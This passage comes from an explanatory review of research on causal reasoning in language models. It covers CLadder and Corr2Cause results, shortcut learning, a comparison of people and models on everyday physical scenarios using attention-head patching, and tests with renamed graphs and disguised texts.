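A recalled answer can still be causal knowledge, as with the causal parrots, but it doesn't show that a model could work out which of two things causes the other if nobody had written about the pair.

### Calculating the effect of an action

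CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, supplies the facts and tests the calculation. A program chooses a causal graph, a type of question and some probabilities, computes the answer, and turns everything into English with templates. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) divides the model's task into two steps, extracting the causal concepts from the text and then applying causal inference to them. The ten types of question cover all three of Pearl's levels, and every answer is yes or no. An item about dropped glasses might read:

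> The floor has a direct effect on breakage. A dropped glass breaks with probability 70% on tile and 30% on carpet. Will laying carpet decrease the chance that the glass breaks?

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested a range of models on them. GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%.

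Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. In questions like the one about carpet, the first two probabilities and the choice of "increase" or "decrease" are almost always enough to give the answer. Comparing the two probabilities is the right method if no confounder affects both the floor and the breakage, but it can mislead if one does. Suppose toddlers' glasses break 90% of the time on tile and 80% on carpet, adults' glasses break 20% and 10% of the time, and toddlers again account for 80% of the falls onto carpet and 20% of those onto tile. Carpet then lowers the breakage rate by 10 points for both groups, yet 66% of glasses that fall on carpet break, compared with 34% on tile. A model that compared only these totals would recommend tile. CLadder can't contain many questions like this, because the first two numbers almost always separate "yes" from "no".

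Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on some of the questions. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, certain probabilities in it and the presence of words like "increase". It answered 86.8% of the remaining questions correctly. It got every question about collider bias right, because the answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one thing affects another and always "yes" when it asks whether one thing does not affect another.

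Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Copies of CLadder's data have been online since 2023, so Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned its patterns in training.

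The scores for individual types of question fit this explanation only in part (figures in percent):

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactual with no element of chance | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

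The random forest did no better than guessing on the counterfactual questions, but both language models nearly always got them right, so the models weren't combining those surface features to answer them. Sol also did badly on collider bias, where the pattern is simplest and a model that had learned CLadder's quirks should have done best. Recall of everyday facts doesn't explain the high scores either. GPT-4 lost about 5 points when nonsense words replaced familiar nouns, but GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on that version of the test and 95.2% on one whose causal relations contradict common sense.

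Clarke and colleagues also removed information that the calculation needs. Deleting the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 points. Deleting probabilities lowered them much more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Legitimate reasoning could explain some of that remaining success. For example, if X and Y both cause V and nothing else connects X and Y, changing X can't affect Y, whatever the probabilities are.

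Deleting a single token from a question can change a model's answers in ways that legitimate reasoning can't explain. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 trials, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about different variables, it was right only 8% of the time.

Finally, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. Nine tests of commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to Sol with reasoning, all gave scores between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. They conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may partly explain why such different models all scored within about two points of chance. *CounterBench* (2025), which introduced the questions, also tried a prompt that led models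 through extracting the graph and formalising the question. Learned patterns don't easily explain the near-chance scores either, because the random forest's patterns carried over to CounterBench, so models that relied on the same ones should have beaten chance.

### From correlations to causes

CLadder states the causal graph, while Corr2Cause asks the model to work backwards to it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built more than 200,000 problems, each with a list of correlations and independencies and a causal claim to judge. A simple one might be:

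> A correlates with C, and B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

It does, because under the test's assumptions only A → C ← B fits the facts. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph the facts allow, so one that holds in only some Markov equivalent graphs is invalid.

The 17 models in the original study did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped until Jin and colleagues changed the variables' names or reworded the problems. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) cites a drop in one fine-tuned model's F1 score from 94.7 to 55.5 after paraphrasing. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. It is a better measure than accuracy here because about 85% of the claims are invalid, so a model could reach about 85% accuracy by rejecting every claim.

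Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested two reasoning models from early 2025:

| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 with four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 20.4 | |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

The four prompts took the models through a standard algorithm. The models had to find the skeleton, identify the v-structures, orient any other arrows that could point only one way, and judge the claim. o3-mini was almost perfect in the first two steps and made most of its mistakes in the last. Even the single prompt named the algorithm and outlined its steps, so part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the instructions. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a method for inferring causes, not whether it would choose that method unaided. Recall of facts can't explain the results, because the variables are letters like A and B that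 don't refer to anything.

Newer tests are closer to real work. *CausalDS* (2026) has models act as data scientists on causal problems. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 Astra came first with a pass rate of 96.1%. In another, the open model GLM 5.3 came first and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 90.4%. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 open-ended "what if" questions from the sciences and humanities. They converted each answer into a causal graph of events, states and mechanisms, and found missing links, graphs that broke into separate pieces, and answers that drifted away from the premise, even where the prose was fluent. So current models do very well on some well-defined causal problems, but have more trouble keeping a long chain of consequences coherent.

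### Everyday scenarios with one word changed

A test given only to models can't show whether people make the same mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. The 433 problems cover changes in the state and position of objects, directions relative to a person, and compass directions. In one version of each scenario, the subject chooses between two outcomes, and in the other, the subject is given the outcome and chooses what led to it.

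In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. When the soup is on the stove, people and models both correctly answered that it gets warmer. When the soup is on the table, the correct answer is that it gets colder, but both tended to get this wrong. People did much better at inferring where the soup was from how its temperature changed. Told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly answered that it was on the table.

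People recruited online were right 71% of the time on average, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. The open model Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters did about as well as people. The 12-billion-parameter model scored only 61% but had the most human-like pattern of successes and errors. Across the 22 combinations of topic and version, this smaller model's results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. The two most accurate models were less human-like because they avoided mistakes that people made.

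Irrelevant details strongly affected people's answers. When there was coffee on the table, 79% of people realised that turning on the stove wouldn't warm it, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot would wet the table as they were to think this of an empty jar. The models' accuracy on such variations correlated moderately with people's, at 0.40 for the smaller Gemma 4.

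Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. A second group of people saw the questions they had answered wrongly again later in the session, and an earlier mistake multiplied the odds of another mistake on the same question by 3.8. But some "errors" may be sensible readings of the story. Storytellers rarely mention a stove that has nothing to do with the stew, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew.

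### Which attention heads make a model answer like a person

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the open models' attention heads (which they also call neurons). For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the causal or spatial relation, and therefore the right answer, and three that changed the content but kept the same answer. For example, changing "north" to "south" in "The painting is north of Ali" changes the relation, while replacing the painting with a mountain changes only the content.

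Researchers took a single attention head's activations on the original problem and replaced them with its activations on a variant that had either a new relation or new content. They then measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. A head is abstraction-sensitive if activations from the new-relation variants have more effect, and content-sensitive if those from the new-content variants do. The models had both kinds of heads, and the content-sensitive ones were mostly in earlier layers.

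Next, they switched off the smaller Gemma 4's most content-sensitive heads, and its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The overall result was the same across the 15 models in this analysis. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes the models answer like people, and that people probably rely on it too in everyday causal reasoning.

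The design partly favours this result. A head that responded only to "north of" would respond the same way to a painting and a mountain, so it couldn't reproduce a human tendency to treat the two differently. Accuracy is more relevant to causal knowledge, and removing content-sensitive heads also reduced it more than removing abstraction-sensitive ones, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker. The study didn't examine feed-forward networks, which could contain abstract knowledge, or the internal workings of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, the models that made the fewest mistakes.

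### Does inconsistency disprove a world model?

Most of the people in this study could presumably explain, if asked to think again, why a stove doesn't warm stew on a table. Yet they would lack a world model of stoves by a standard that critics often apply to language models. These critics argue that a system with a world model would give the same answer to two problems with the same structure, so a model that fails when one irrelevant word changes must not have one.

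An inconsistent pair of answers is evidence that the system didn't rely solely on a content-independent world model to produce them. The system may still have such a model and use it at other times, much as Othello-GPT seemed to contain both a model of the board and a shortcut. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their results don't rule out world models in either people or machines.

However, the comparison doesn't give much positive support for a causal world model in language models. The experiments with attention heads suggest that the mistakes models share with humans come mainly from sensitivity to content, so these mistakes are weak evidence that models also share the human understanding behind them. Better evidence would be answers that remain correct when either the content or the relation changes.

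### Recognising a graph whose nodes have new names

Two other studies changed a structure's labels while keeping the structure intact, and got nearly opposite results. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B whether two undirected graphs were isomorphic, using two prompts and three ways of writing a graph as text.

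In 400 pairs, the two graphs had different structures. Each graph had between 8 and 15 nodes, and in a quarter of the pairs the two graphs had the same number of nodes, the same number of edges and the same set of edge counts per node. The models correctly called between 91.5% and 100% of the pairs different, depending on the model, prompt and format. In another 400 pairs, the second graph was a copy of the first with its nodes renumbered. The models recognised between 0% and 39.2% of these copies. Llama got the best result when its prompt included an explanation of isomorphism and a note that node names were arbitrary.

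A program that always answered "different" would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, and Gemini's scores were almost exactly the same. Its perfect score on the first set is therefore no evidence that it compared the graphs, and its failure on the second doesn't show that the new names confused it. Testing for that confusion would have required pairs of identical graphs with identical names, which Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge they didn't include. A model that called even those pairs different would just be biased towards that answer.

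The format was also demanding because the models had to give only a label, without writing out any reasoning, and half the copies had 15 or 20 nodes. All three models are now old, so we can infer little from the study about what a current reasoning model would do.

### Recovering a text whose words are nonsense

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with randomly chosen invented words, which gave no clue to the meanings of the originals. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and most small words such as "if" and "in". They then asked models to translate the result into English.

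One passage explained that US federal law overrides state law, using labels on hearing aids as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle almost word for word but put cigarettes in place of hearing aids. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the original passage even when "BLANK" replaced every content word, and it correctly named Massachusetts as the state in the example.

The legal passage came from a published paper, so the models may have seen it in training. To rule this out, the researchers also used a sports article on the day it appeared. In the disguised version, a player who had "88 receptions for 884 yards" instead "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the original phrase exactly, but it got both teams wrong and described seven mediocre years as seasons of steady growth.

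Context can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. In a disguised Reddit post, someone asked whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 interpreted this as a question about the safety of the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about a Dutch smoked meat, though one made from beef instead of pork.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had models translate 150 passages of 250 words and plotted how similar the translations were to the originals, but they have not yet published a full analysis. The examples are still hard to explain as recall of whole passages, because the disguised texts were new. The models must have matched the pattern of small words, endings and repeated nonsense words to kinds of text from their training.

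### How both results can hold

The disguised passages keep far more information than the renumbered graphs. Names have changed in both, but the English in the passages still marks many of the relations. For example, the "if" in "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint" introduces a condition even though the reader doesn't know what a phlaint is. In the graphs, every edge means only that two nodes are connected. Labelled relations rule out most wrong matches early, just as atom types helped networks find parts of molecules in the chemistry examples.

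Familiarity also helps. A reader who recognises the style of a sports report can supply "yards" from memory. A random graph of 15 nodes has no familiar pattern, so a model has to compare it with its copy edge by edge. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented languages, similarly reports that following rules becomes noticeably harder for models when they can't use existing structure in familiar ways.

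The two tests also have different standards. A translation can get the teams, the meat and the player's record wrong and still convey the general sense, but one misplaced edge makes two graphs non-isomorphic. An approximate match to a known pattern is therefore enough for the translation task but of little use for the graph task.

Causal reasoning often needs an exact match. The sports translation kept the subject, the numbers and the shape of the argument, but it reversed a judgement about the player that bore on whether he was worth the money. Similarly, a model could recognise a disguised passage about a wet street but reverse one causal arrow, which would be enough to make its advice about what to dry wrong.
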